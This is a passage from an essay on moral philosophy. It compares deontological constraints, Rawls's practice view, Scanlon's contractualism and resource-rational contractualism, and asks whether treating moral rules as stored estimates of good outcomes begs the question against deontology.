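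*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues against the duty to compensate itself, partly because the duty conflicts with a plausible version of luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that people should not end up worse off than others through bad luck. The shipowner did not cause the storm, and it is not obvious why he should bear all of the loss. Thomson allows that the two sides may sometimes share the loss, or that insurance may cover it, but she denies that the person in need can simply leave the other to pay.

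### Persons and things

The young man in the surgeon case has made no promise, and nobody has promised him anything. If he has a claim not to be cut up, it must come from something other than a past act. Kant argued in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that such a claim comes from what a person is.

Most things are valuable only because somebody wants or needs them. Kant thought that if all value were conditional like this, no moral principle could hold unconditionally. Something must therefore have value in itself, and he argued that rational beings do. Each of us has to regard our own existence as an end and not just as a tool. Every other rational being does the same, on the same rational ground, so each of us has to recognise the others as ends too. Kant presented this last step as a postulate and said he would justify it later in the book. He concluded that we must treat humanity,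 in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

You use a baker as a means of getting bread, but not merely as a means, because the baker can share in the purpose of the exchange. Kant's example of merely using someone is a man who needs money and borrows it with a promise to repay, knowing that he never will. The lender cannot share in this purpose, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. The wrong is complete when the lender hands over the money. If the borrower unexpectedly won a lottery and repaid the loan with interest, he would still have used the lender. Someone who learned about false promises only from their results would have to count that loan as a success.

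Kant also tested the borrower's plan by supposing that everybody in need acted on it. Nobody would then believe promises to repay, so the plan would defeat itself. Mill complained that Kant had shown only that nobody would want the consequences of universal lying. But Kant's point was that the borrower relies on other people to keep a rule while making an exception for himself. He does this even when one more lie would not affect how much people trust one another.

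Kant explained the special value of persons by contrasting price with dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by something equivalent, but a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. He added that the principle could not come from experience, because it applies to all rational beings, and no amount of experience could establish that. In this it differs from a running average, which depends entirely on the cases that went into it.

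Kant's principle gives an attractive explanation of why most people distinguish between the switch and footbridge cases. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley, while the five would be just as safe if the workman on the side track weren't there. But in *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson had already described a version of the switch case that challenges this explanation. In this version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley would hit them from the other side if the one workman's body did not stop it. He is now a means of saving them, but Thomson doubted that an extra stretch of track could make it wrong to throw the switch.

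Critics can also ask why dignity should forbid killing one person to save five, since the five have dignity too. Kant answers that a person's worth limits what others may do to them, and is not a quantity to be maximized. A critic can accept that persons have no equivalent and still ask why observing such limits is the right response to their value.

Kant believed in duties to oneself, so he did not think that consent could justify everything. He held that people may not maim or kill themselves to escape a burdensome life, although he left open cases such as amputating a limb to survive. The power to release others from a duty therefore fits Thomson's account of claims better than it fits Kant's view.

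### One life and another

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, used Kant's principle to defend side constraints. He began with a natural argument against them. People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and they save money for their old age. If a person can reasonably accept a small loss for a larger gain, perhaps society should accept a loss to one of its members for a larger gain to others.

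Nozick replied that society is not a further person who suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. If a visit to the dentist causes you 2 units of pain and prevents 10, you end up 8 units better off. If the surgeon kills the young man to save five patients, the net gain is four lives, but no one person receives that gain. The young man loses his only life, and the benefit goes to five other people. Nozick thought that using him this way fails to respect the fact that he is a separate person.

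A learner that adds up the gains and losses in each past case and keeps a running average of the totals has no record of who gained and who lost. If the averages were equal, it would store the same number for a practice in which people accept losses for their own benefit as for one in which some people always lose and others always gain. A consequentialist can add a concern for fair distribution to the score, which would make equal sharing better than unequal sharing but would not give any particular person a veto.

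A consequentialist can add up gains and losses, however, without believing in a social super-person. She can say that five people matter more than one precisely because each is a separate person with only one life. Most people accept this when they agree that you may throw the switch, even though the workman on the side track gets nothing in return. The separateness of persons shows that nobody compensates him for his death, but not that his death can never be the lesser evil.

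Nozick therefore needs a further premise about the difference between using a person and letting a person suffer. He supplied one by saying that side constraints forbid only specified ways of using people, above all physical aggression. But we can't work out which ways are forbidden just from the fact that people lead separate lives. Nozick recognised that a critic might accept the importance of this fact and still deny that it rules out all aggression.

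According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, these rights come before any institution or social contract and constrain both. That separates Nozick from contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon, who derive moral requirements from principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

### Constraints that can give way

A duty can have a ground of its own and still give way to something more important. Of these writers, Kant is the closest to absolutism. Ross read him as allowing no exception to the duties to keep promises, pay debts and tell the truth, even to relieve distress, and disagreed with him. Thomson found it plausible that you may infringe a claim if that would produce sufficiently more good. Nozick mostly avoided the question, leaving open in a footnote whether people may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

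Rawling distinguishes absolute constraints from threshold constraints by the strength of the reasons they give. If there is an absolute constraint against killing innocent people, your reason not to do it is infinitely strong, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. With a threshold constraint, the reason is finite but stronger than the value of the results would make it.

Suppose a promise adds 20 points to the case for keeping it, on top of anything that depends on the results. Ross gave no such figures and thought no general rule could supply them, but a number makes the contrast with a stored estimate easier to see. The agent in the earlier example knows that breaking a promise scores −10 on average, with a variance of 25, and combines this with an estimate of the present case. If the rule is only a stored estimate, the agent should break the promise when the combined figure is above 0.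 If the promise also has a weight of 20, the combined figure has to be above 20.

| Error variance of the agent's estimate | Estimated gain needed if the rule is only a stored estimate | Estimated gain needed if the promise adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above +40 | above +140 |
| 25 | above +10 | above +50 |
| 4 | above +1.6 | above +24.8 |
| 0 | above 0 | above +20 |

If the promise has weight of its own, the gain needed to justify breaking it never falls below 20, however good the agent's judgment becomes. But you can't tell which view someone holds from how strictly they keep promises, because a consequentialist with poor judgment needs an estimated gain of more than 40, while a threshold deontologist with perfect judgment needs only a little over 20.

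Infinite weights cause a problem when an agent is uncertain. If any chance of killing an innocent person counted as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion risk would outweigh every finite benefit, and nobody could permissibly drive a car. Absolutists can avoid this by forbidding only intentional killing, as in Rawling's example. But they still have to explain what someone who intends to kill an attacker should do when only 99% sure that the target is not innocent.

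An example of Nozick's illustrates a difficulty with thresholds. Suppose someone lends you a tool on the condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain would be above some amount. You can't use it entirely as you like, but it is still a tool. A person whom others may sacrifice whenever the gain is large enough might likewise seem to be a tool. A threshold deontologist can reply that the condition on the tool protects its owner. If you break the tool, you are accountable to its owner, and the tool has no claim to an apology or compensation. On Thomson's account, a person whose right gives way does have such a claim, even if no payment could make up for the loss of a life.

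It is also hard to say where a threshold lies. Ross offered no formula, only careful reflection on each case, which he admitted was highly fallible. He pointed out that utilitarians who value both knowledge and pleasure have no formula for comparing those either. If a constraint works as a finite weight, the balance of reasons changes only slightly as the gain crosses the threshold. If a promise has a weight of 20, the case for keeping it is 1 point ahead when breaking it would bring a guaranteed gain of 19, and 1 point behind when the guaranteed gain is 21.

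## Rules as practices and agreements

Some philosophers agree with Ross that Ted should keep his promise to Ed even if breaking it would do slightly more good, but still defend the rule about promises by what it does for people. John Rawls treats the rule as part of a practice, which people can have good reason to maintain because of its results. T. M. Scanlon treats it as a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A recent psychological theory suggests that moral rules are stored results of bargains rather than of calculations about the total good.

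### Rules that define an activity

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) compares two ways a utilitarian can think about rules. On the summary view, people first decide particular cases by asking what would do the most good. When they keep reaching the same decision in similar cases, they record it as a rule. For example, someone might decide several times not to tell a dying patient what the illness is, and then adopt a rule against telling. The legal philosopher John Austin, whom Rawls quotes, called such rules "handy abridgments" of the considerations behind them, and thought that in rare cases people should put the rule aside and calculate the consequences. Rawls points out that on this view a society of people who calculated without effort or error would have no rules at all.

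On the practice view, rules define an activity. You can throw a ball or slide along the ground without a game of baseball, but you can't steal a base without a game whose rules make your slide count as stealing one. So nobody could have arrived at those rules by stealing bases many times and noting the results. A player also can't treat the rules as advice. If a batter said it would be best on the whole for him to have four strikes this time instead of three, people would assume he was joking.

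Rawls thought that promising is a practice too. Saying "I promise" commits you only where people already understand that one keeps promises. So the rule cannot have started as a record of past cases in which keeping a promise turned out best, because there were no promises before the rule existed. A model-free learner who grows up with the practice can still attach a value to keeping promises, but that value is an estimate of how well things go when people follow a rule that already exists.

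This defeats the claim that the rule about promises is a summary, but one can still justify the practice by its results. Suppose Ed will lose a harvest worth 1,000 units if Ted fails to come, and could hire a reserve worker for 100. If promisors may break their word whenever something better turns up, which happens one time in five, Ed's expected loss from relying on Ted is 200. He will hire the reserve worker, and the promise will save him nothing. If promisors may break their word only in emergencies, which happen one time in fifty, his expected loss is 20, so he can rely on Ted and save the 100. A utilitarian therefore has good reason to want a practice in which Ted may not decide by adding up the results. In Rawls's words, "The promisor is bound because he promised". Ted can still ask whether his case falls under one of the excuses that the practice allows, and extremely severe consequences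 may be one of them.

The idea is much older than Rawls. In a 1712 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, George Berkeley wrote that people should design moral rules for the good of mankind but let the rules directly shape what they do.

Rawls used the same distinction to answer an objection about punishment. The philosopher E. F. Carritt had argued that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if everyone believed him guilty and his death would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this. He imagined an institution called "telishment", which lets senior judges and officials frame an innocent person during a crime wave whenever they think it best for society. These officials would be hard to check, and citizens would not know whether a convicted man had done anything or whether they would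 be next. Rawls concluded that telishment's results are unlikely to justify it. A legislator who judges institutions by their future effects will prefer one in which judges punish people only for crimes they have committed.

He treated the deathbed promise similarly. A son who made his dying father a promise that nobody else knows about cannot excuse breaking it by saying that doing so was best on the whole. The son could instead ask, as a reformer, whether the practice of promising should allow that excuse. But people often want to make and receive promises of this kind, and they couldn't if the excuse were available.

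However, the comparison with baseball has a weakness. Ted can break his promise, whereas nothing a batter did would count as taking a fourth strike. If Ted did break it, the rules of promising would not accept "it was best on the whole" as an excuse, but that doesn't answer Smart's charge of rule-worship. Rawls has shown why people would want a practice that denies Ted this excuse, but he needs a further premise to show that Ted ought to respect the practice when breaking his promise would do more good.

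The practice view also covers only some moral rules. Rawls allowed that many rules are summaries, and he argued only that promising and punishment are practices. People could kill one another before there were rules about killing, so the rule against killing doesn't define the act the way the rules of promising define a promise. The argument therefore doesn't cover the surgeon case, unless the surgeon's duties come from the practice of medicine. Even then, most people would think it just as wrong for a passer-by to take the young man's organs.

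### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualism is the view that right acts are those allowed by principles people could agree to or could not reasonably reject. Scanlon (2025) defends and revises the best-known version in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. On this version, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To apply the test, you consider each position people could be in under a principle, and ask whether someone in that position has strong enough reasons to reject the principle, given everybody else's reasons. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. On his view, morality depends on the reasons people have, whether or not anyone ever agrees.

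Somebody in desperate need whom only Ted could help would have good reason to reject a principle of always keeping promises. A principle of breaking a promise whenever a third party would gain more than the promisee would lose would make assurances meaningless. People have strong reasons to want to give and receive assurances, so they could reasonably reject that principle too. Nobody could reasonably reject a principle that makes promises binding except when breaking one is the only way to help someone in serious need. It does not burden Ted unfairly, because he could have avoided the burden by not promising. So Ted should help Ed with his harvest and forgo the extra unit of good, as Ross thought.

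In hard cases, Ross would weigh the duty to keep the promise against the duty to help, whereas Scanlon thinks it is clearer to ask which exceptions a principle must contain so that nobody has sufficient reason to reject it. He doesn't believe anyone can state in advance how serious the need must be to justify an exception. For the deathbed promise, he would ask how strong people's reasons are for wanting to be able to make promises that bind even then, and he accepts that the answer may be unclear.

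People's reasons for rejecting these principles depend largely on how the principles would affect their lives, so the principles can look like a consequentialist's rules. But Scanlon doesn't regard them as an indirect way of getting good results from individual acts. You want nobody to enter your house without permission, and you also want to be confident that nobody will. Other people's acceptance of a principle can give you this kind of assurance, which Mill called "security", but a single act of staying out can't. A principle that allowed exceptions whenever they did more good would take that assurance away, so you could reasonably reject it.

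Smart could reply that one secret breach takes away nobody's assurance. Scanlon answers that the test applies to the principle that would permit the breach, and people have reason to reject a principle that permits secret breaches. Someone who cares only about total results can refuse to apply this test. Scanlon therefore needs a premise of his own, that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify to each of them. He admits that some philosophers find this foundation too weak, and says he doesn't see how to go deeper.

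Derek Parfit argued that this kind of contractualism demands too much. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Scanlon had once written that it would be unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden others much more. That seems to imply that Grey must give up the organ, although most people think he may keep it. Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only the effects of one operation. If people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more years from it, White could not count on keeping this one, because he might have to give it to somebody who would benefit even more. Everyone is both a possible donor and a possible recipient, and Scanlon thinks that the wish for secure possession of one's own organs outweighs the demand for other people's. Pulling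 a drowning child out of a pond is different because it burdens the rescuer little, and a general duty to do it doesn't make being rescued any less valuable.

The same reasoning gives the young man in the surgeon case an objection of his own. Thomson complained that consequentialists could defend him only by pointing to other patients who would avoid their doctors. On Scanlon's view, the young man, like anyone, has reason to reject a principle that would let surgeons take his organs.

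But Scanlon has also changed his mind about numbers, which makes this case harder. He used to compare a person's reason for rejecting a principle only with the strongest reason of any one other person. He now thinks that all the opposing reasons count. If a rescuer can save either one stranger on a rock or several on another, the lone stranger's reason to want rescue counterbalances the equal reason of one member of the group, and the other members' reasons make it unreasonable for the lone stranger to object to saving the group. If the five patients' reasons to want to live count in the same way, the young man's wish to live is not enough by itself to rule out operating, and the case against it has to rest on the security that everyone wants.

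Scanlon himself raises a further difficulty. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how to compare the wish to keep one's own organs with the wish to be able to demand someone else's. It would be odd if the obvious judgment depended on the uncertain comparison. Thomson avoids the problem by treating Grey's entitlement as a moral fact that doesn't depend on such a comparison. Scanlon answers that she must then explain to the people who need organs why they should accept his entitlement.

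The philosopher Liam Murphy objects that Scanlon and rule-consequentialists both treat morality as imaginary legislation. Real legislators can judge a law by its effects because enforcement and public acceptance ensure that most people will comply. Moral philosophers have no reason to assume any particular level of compliance, so Murphy thinks the effects a principle would have if people accepted it are irrelevant. Scanlon's recent work partly answers this objection. You have reason to want a particular person to accept a principle against hurting you or lying to you, however many others accept it. Rules about privacy or pollution do depend on what others do. In those cases, Scanlon says, the wrong is breaking a reasonable established norm or, where none exists, making no effort to help establish one.

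### Shortcuts to a bargain

Rawls and Scanlon wrote about what justifies rules, while Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, use the idea of agreement to explain how people think. They suggest that the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests would be for everyone affected to meet and negotiate. Doing this every time would take far too long, so people use "resource-rational" shortcuts, which come close to the same result with less time and effort.

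People can save effort by predicting the outcome of a negotiation instead of holding it. They can imagine what the other person would accept, as you might before taking a snack from a colleague's desk, or they can generalise from past agreements. They can also make one agreement cover many cases. This might be a rule about acts, such as leaving a 20% tip for good service, or an understanding about how much weight to give each person's interests, which lets anyone work out which act does best overall. On this theory, following a rule and comparing harms and benefits are both shortcuts to what people would agree to if they bargained.

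Levine and colleagues use a simple example to show that bargaining and maximising can give different answers. Two people, whom we can call Ana and Ben, must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ana and $2 to Ben. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers will choose the division with the largest product of their gains. If Ana gets *x* tokens, she gains *x* dollars and Ben gains 2(10 − *x*) dollars. The product is 2*x*(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5.

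| Tokens for Ana | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 2 | $2 | $16 | $18 | 32 |
| 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 8 | $8 | $4 | $12 | 32 |
| 10 | $10 | $0 | $10 | 0 |

Giving all ten tokens to Ben produces the largest sum, but Ana would have no reason to agree to that. The Nash solution gives them five each. It would still do so if a token were worth $100 to Ben, because multiplying all of one person's gains by the same number doesn't change which division has the largest product of gains.

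Now suppose that people often have to divide things in this way, and that they remember the rule "split it equally" to avoid bargaining each time. They are reusing a stored result, as the stored-estimate account says people do. But the rule is wrong as an estimate of which division does the most good, since an equal split always totals $5 less than the best division. A model-free learner that scored each division by its total would store a value of 15 for splitting equally and 20 for giving everything to Ben, and would learn to do the latter. So even conclusive evidence that people store their moral rules would not show that the rules are stored estimates of total good.

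Levine and colleagues think their theory also fits how people weigh one another's interests. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' needs a lot of weight during the school day, and much less while visiting his parents over the holidays. If he were trying to maximise total welfare, his pupils' interests should count the same all year. The difference makes more sense if he has in effect agreed to look after them at certain times.

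The theory has the uncomfortable implication that people with less bargaining power get less. Suppose Ben could get $8 from somebody else if the talks failed. His gain from a deal is then only 12 − 2*x*, and the product *x*(12 − 2*x*) is largest when *x* is 3. Ana therefore gets three tokens and Ben gets seven, because he needs the deal less. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a worker with no alternative may accept terrible pay and conditions, and that many people think this is wrong even though both sides gain. Scanlon's test avoids this problem because it gives people's reasons the same weight even when they have little to bargain with. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who are interested in the theory as a guide for AI systems, would base it on impartial deliberation instead.

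### What the shortcuts approximate

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that accepted the theory for publication, ran commentaries on it in June 2026. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues use the commentaries to revise the theory and clarify its limits.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the ideal behind people's shortcuts. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, point out that other moral theories can also be combined with limits on time and effort. Their main example is global consequentialism, which judges everything, including acts, rules and motives, by its results. A global consequentialist could say that the token example leaves out most of the consequences. If Ana always received nothing, she might stop cooperating with Ben, and if the lost cooperation cost more than $5 each time,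 splitting equally would produce the larger total.

According to Levine and colleagues, people in many cultures divide windfalls equally even when no such trouble could follow, as with an anonymous stranger they will never deal with again. But like the sated rat, they may be carrying over a habit from dealings in which unequal shares do cause trouble. The behaviour fits both explanations, so it doesn't establish which ideal the rule approximates.

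Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, think the theory misses what is most distinctive about morality. People experience moral norms, unlike bargains, as imposed on them from outside, and don't feel free to change, invent or ignore them. A town can agree to change its parking rules, but hardly anyone thinks an agreement could make slavery acceptable.

Levine and colleagues could explain part of this experience by how people store rules. Someone who learns a rule without learning its origin may well feel that it comes from outside. But anyone who thinks rules are stored estimates of total good can give the same explanation, so it doesn't favour the bargaining account. A deontologist can say more simply that some norms really are independent of what people agree to. That would explain the experience only if people are sensitive to such norms, which is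 disputed.

Another commentary extends the theory to institutions, which it treats as agreements that people have computed in advance. A school with a fixed rule for allocating places doesn't have to negotiate with every family. If circumstances change and the rule becomes too rigid, people have a reason to renegotiate it. The result is stored in the institution as well as in people's memories, so somebody can follow the rules without having learned anything from the outcomes that led others to adopt them, which brings the theory closer to Rawls.

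Animals and future people are a problem for any theory based on bargaining, because they cannot negotiate and have nothing to offer in return for good treatment. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their own theory has trouble explaining, including judgments about both these groups, and overstate how many are hard for consequentialists and deontologists to explain. The evidence Kahane and Caviola review in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* supports Lloyd on animals. They conclude that most people accept side constraints against harming animals, though much weaker ones than they accept for humans. Some philosophers have assumed instead that most people hold a view Nozick raised as a possibility, utilitarianism for animals and deontology for humans. Under a bargaining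 theory, people could agree to protect the animals they care about, but an animal that nobody cared about would have no protection.

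## Whether the stored-estimate account begs the question

Splitting tokens equally can be the stored result of a bargain and still be a poor estimate of which division does the most good. So anyone who thinks moral rules are estimates of consequences needs a reason to measure them by consequences. Deontologists complain that defenders of the stored-estimate account usually assume this standard without arguing for it.

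*Deontology for Consequentialists* (Alicorn, 2010), a post on LessWrong, a forum where consequentialism is popular, shows how the complaint arises. Alicorn explained that consequentialists judge an act by what happens after it, while deontologists judge it by facts from before or during it, such as an earlier promise, the agent's intention or other people's rights. A consequentialist who hears that lying is wrong may take this to mean that lies tend to give people false beliefs. But if the rule exists to give people accurate beliefs, you should lie to a listener who you know will believe the opposite of whatever you say. Someone who has sworn an oath to be honest may think that the oath still applies in this case.

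One commenter replied that deontology seemed like "beginner's ethics". He or she argued that people who can't calculate consequences reliably fall back on cached rules that seem to work most of the time, then treat them as axioms. Another reader objected that choosing rules for their good results is rule-consequentialism, not deontology. The commenter answered that this would be true only if people chose the rules consciously, and that they probably absorbed them unconsciously, as they do other deep preferences in childhood.

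This answer defends the psychological claim, since people can learn from results without noticing. But the comment also implies that deontologists are making a mistake, and whether they are depends on what it means for a rule to "work". A rule against lying may work in the sense of producing good results, but that doesn't show that it correctly states what you owe a listener.

### The objection step by step

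The deontologist's objection has five premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a rule an accurate or inaccurate estimate, you need a standard to compare it with.
2. The stored-estimate account compares moral rules with the value of the outcomes they lead to.
3. Outcomes are the whole standard for a moral rule only if nothing else makes acts right or wrong.
4. Consequentialists believe that nothing else does, and deontologists deny it.
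5. An argument against deontology begs the question if it relies on something deontologists deny and gives no independent reason for it.
6. So nobody can refute deontology just by showing that deontological rules are inaccurate estimates of the best outcome.

The psychologist Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, compares overgeneralised moral rules to a mistake in geometry. Students who learn to find the area of a parallelogram by multiplying base by height often use the same formula on other shapes. If a trapezoid has parallel sides of 6 and 2 and a height of 4, multiplying the longer side by the height gives 24, but the area is 16. Nobody disputes the right answer here, as in Sunstein's word-counting example. Following the rule against killing one patient to save five leads to four more deaths than breaking it, but that is an error only if the rule was supposed to give the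 best outcome.

Begging the question is a fault in an argument, so the objection doesn't show that the stored-estimate account is false. Smart can hold that only results matter, just as Ross can hold that promises matter too. The objection also doesn't count against the psychological and practical claims. It applies when someone infers the grounding claim from either one without a further premise.

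The psychological claim would support the moral one if a rule bound people only for the sake of whatever caused them to adopt it. Another reply under Alicorn's post suggests why consequentialists should be reluctant to accept this premise. Joy, curiosity and love probably also began as heuristics, which evolution favoured because they led to more offspring. If things mattered only for the sake of what caused them, love would matter only as a means of having descendants.

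The practical claim needs a different premise, perhaps that any rule that does good is binding only because it does good. But customers are entitled to correct change even though giving it also helps a shopkeeper keep them, so the usefulness of honesty does not rule out a right to it.

### An attempt to supply the missing premise

Baron tried to avoid circularity. He argues that people endorse norms to get others to follow them. To find out which norms we have reason to endorse, we have to put aside the norms we already hold, because otherwise we would be using them to justify themselves. That leaves our goals, including helping other people. He concludes that we should endorse whatever norms best achieve our goals, and that those are norms about consequences.

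In Baron's example, a girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease, and a vaccine that would prevent it has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She has good reason to want you to follow a norm that tells you to vaccinate her, and no reason to want you to care whether a death would result from your act or your failure to act. When researchers asked people to make a similar choice as parents, most would not accept a vaccine risk close to the risk from the disease. Those who were reluctant would accept about 5 in 10,000 on average. Baron reports that this reluctance largely disappeared when people heard an argument based on the Golden Rule.

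This is a good argument about vaccines, but a deontologist can accept it. The girl gets the benefit and bears the risk, as with Nozick's visit to the dentist, and Kant or Scanlon could also tell you to consider her position. In the surgeon case, the young man gets nothing in return for his life. Baron could ask what the six people would want if none of them knew who was healthy. Each would have a five in six chance of dying if the surgeon did nothing and a one in six chance if the surgeon operated, so each would have a reason to favour operating. But the young man knows he is the healthy one, and he objects that nobody has asked for his consent.

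Baron's way of setting norms aside is also less neutral than it looks. He defines goals as the motives we have for doing anything. By that definition, wanting to keep your word because you gave it is a goal, and a norm of keeping promises would serve it directly. Baron excludes goals that come from moral commitments, but then it is no longer true by definition that the remaining goals are our only reasons. A deontologist would say that he has excluded only the evidence for deontology. His argument isn't simply circular, because it gives an independent reason for the grounding claim, but that reason depends on a view about motives that deontologists need not accept.

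### Cases in which breaking the rule does more good

Cases in which everyone knows that breaking a moral rule has the better result might seem to settle the matter. If the rule is only an estimate of consequences, it should lose all its authority in these cases, as an almanac does once a sailor has a perfect calculation, but it should keep some if it has a basis other than consequences.

These predictions are about what people ought to do. The two sides largely agree on what people will think. Both expect most people to condemn the secret transplant, either because the young man has a right or because a stored value, like the rat's, has outlasted its purpose. Suppose the chance that most people will condemn the operation is 90% if the stored-estimate account is true and 95% if deontology is true. If most people do condemn it, someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely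 should lower the probability of the stored-estimate account only slightly, from 50% to 48.6%.

Consequentialists sometimes add that people can't fully accept the facts stipulated in the story. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), argues that the supposedly beneficial acts in such cases seem morally reckless, and that stipulating a good result doesn't remove our aversion to recklessness. This is plausible for the transplant, but less so for a study in which people judged the results for themselves. Baron and a colleague asked people about reforms that would force everyone to cooperate, including a 100% tax on gasoline to reduce global warming. Only 39% would vote for the tax, but 48% of those who would vote against it thought it would do more good than harm. Of these opponents, 85% said that the tax was unfair, 75% that it would harm some people and 35% that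 it would take away a choice people should have.

Baron regards such answers as overgeneralised rules, but a deontologist can regard them as reasons, because fairness and the wrongness of harming some people to help others are the kind of consideration they expect to count against a beneficial policy. The study is evidence that people knowingly depart from consequentialism, but it can't show whether they are wrong to do so.

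Deontologists also cannot just assume that any moral theory has to fit these reactions. Mikhail (2005), in *moral heuristics or moral competence?*, defends the use of strange cases because researchers throughout the cognitive sciences use unfamiliar stimuli to uncover hidden structure. That is a good reason to study reactions to the footbridge case, but a hidden structure in our intuitions could be mistaken, so deontologists also need a reason to trust them. Consequentialists can explain the reaction by assuming that the intuition misfires, and deontologists can explain it by assuming that the intuition detects a right, but neither explanation is evidence for its assumption.

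One of Baron's findings is harder for a deontologist to explain as moral insight. He and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth-control pills had injured someone, in cases with no clear negligence. People still imposed penalties that could not affect anyone's future behaviour, because the payment would be secret and the company was insured and about to close. Deontologists who believe in retribution normally think punishment should go to those who deserve it, and it isn't clear that these companies did. People may therefore have applied a rule beyond its purpose, but the experiment doesn't show whether that purpose was to deter harm or to give wrongdoers the punishment they deserve.

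### The account as the best explanation

A defender of the stored-estimate account can offer it as an explanation, without assuming that deontologists are mistaken. Both sides can agree on which rules people have, which exceptions they allow and how they react to strange cases. The defender then asks which theory best explains these facts. A doctor who infers measles from a rash doesn't beg the question against a colleague who suspects an allergy, because both accept that the rash is there. Likewise, the defender need not start by assuming that outcomes make acts right.

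Sidgwick made an argument of this kind. He claimed that an estimate of consequences supports both common-sense rules and their accepted exceptions, and that it explains anomalies in ordinary morality that seem unsatisfactory from any other point of view. *Explanations of deontological responses to moral dilemmas*, a forum post, adds that people prefer a larger harm caused by doing nothing to a smaller one caused by acting, in both moral and non-moral choices. A single habit of thought would explain both kinds of choice more simply than a moral insight in the moral cases and a bias in the others.

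There are other explanations of moral rules. In *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), Ritov treats heuristics and deontological rules as separate sources of judgment. People may first adopt a rule because of an automatic emotional reaction, but they then maintain it deliberately. Rules that came from bargains or social practices would also tend to do good, since people would have little reason to keep harmful ones. So the fact that moral rules mostly do good is not strong evidence that people store them as estimates of total good. For stronger evidence, the stored-estimate account would have to predict details that the other explanations get wrong.

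Even if the inference succeeded, it would establish why people think promises are binding, which is the psychological claim, but not what makes them binding.

The defender could say that if we can explain a moral belief without mentioning its supposed ground, we have no reason to believe in that ground. This would turn the explanation into a debunking argument, but the argument would still be incomplete. Suppose Ted learns that his sense of obligation to Ed came entirely from the good results of past promises. He may become less confident that a promise has weight of its own, but he still needs a reason to think that he ought to produce the greatest total good. Sunstein and, for somewhat different reasons, the philosopher Selim Berker have concluded that psychology alone cannot supply this kind of moral premise.

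The inference is more useful when the two sides already share a standard. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), Sunstein maintained that we can identify some moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. But in *Moral heuristics* (2005), he admitted that it is hard to find errors that are both highly intuitive and, on reflection, uncontroversial. A commentary, *Cognitivism, controversy, and moral heuristics* (2005), agreed that opponents of act consequentialism may deny that Sunstein's examples are mistakes, but argued that the examples are mistakes under any theory that gives real weight to consequences. That goes a little too far, because a theory could give real weight to consequences but more weight to a right.

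The argument works where no right is at stake. Baron describes people deciding how much a third party should pay to compensate someone who has gone blind. They awarded more if a restaurant had caused the blindness by breaking sanitary rules than if a mosquito had caused it. People show this preference even when neither the victim nor the injurer knows the cause. The restaurant isn't paying, so the money is not reparation, and the two victims have suffered the same loss. A deontologist can accept that the victims' claims on the third party are equal and that people have carried over a rule from cases in which the injurer pays. The two sides don't agree in this way about the transplant, because they disagree about the young man's right.

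### Rewriting deontology as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers think the disagreement disappears if we describe outcomes more broadly. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, explains how to "consequentialize" a theory by ranking outcomes according to whatever the theory says makes acts right or wrong. James Dreier proposed a similar method in 1993. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the rewritten theory counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the theory forbids it absolutely, the rewritten theory counts a broken promise as so bad that no benefit can outweigh it.

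At first this looks like good news for the stored-estimate account. If we can rewrite every plausible moral theory in this way, then every plausible moral rule tracks outcomes. But the recipe is so powerful that its success would be no evidence for the account, as a silly rule makes clear:

1. Take the rule that everyone must wear a hat on Tuesdays.
2. Count the act itself as part of its outcome, so that going without a hat on a Tuesday produces an outcome containing a bare head.
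3. For each agent, rank every outcome in which that agent obeys the rule above every outcome in which the agent breaks it.
4. Acts that break the rule now always have worse outcomes than acts that obey it.
5. The hat rule therefore tracks outcomes perfectly, and so would almost any other rule that people can obey.

On the stored-estimate account, moral rules are supposed to be special because people keep them for their consequences. If the hat rule also tracks outcomes, then the fact that a rule tracks outcomes isn't evidence that people keep it for that reason. We would be certain to find that a moral rule tracks outcomes whether or not it was a stored estimate, so finding this should not change anyone's confidence that it is one.

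The recipe also leaves nothing to learn from experience. If we subtract 20 points from the score of every broken promise for the breach itself, we must have accepted the rule before scoring the cases. An agent who used these scores would agree about every promise with a threshold deontologist who gives a promise 20 points of its own, but they would still disagree about why promises bind.

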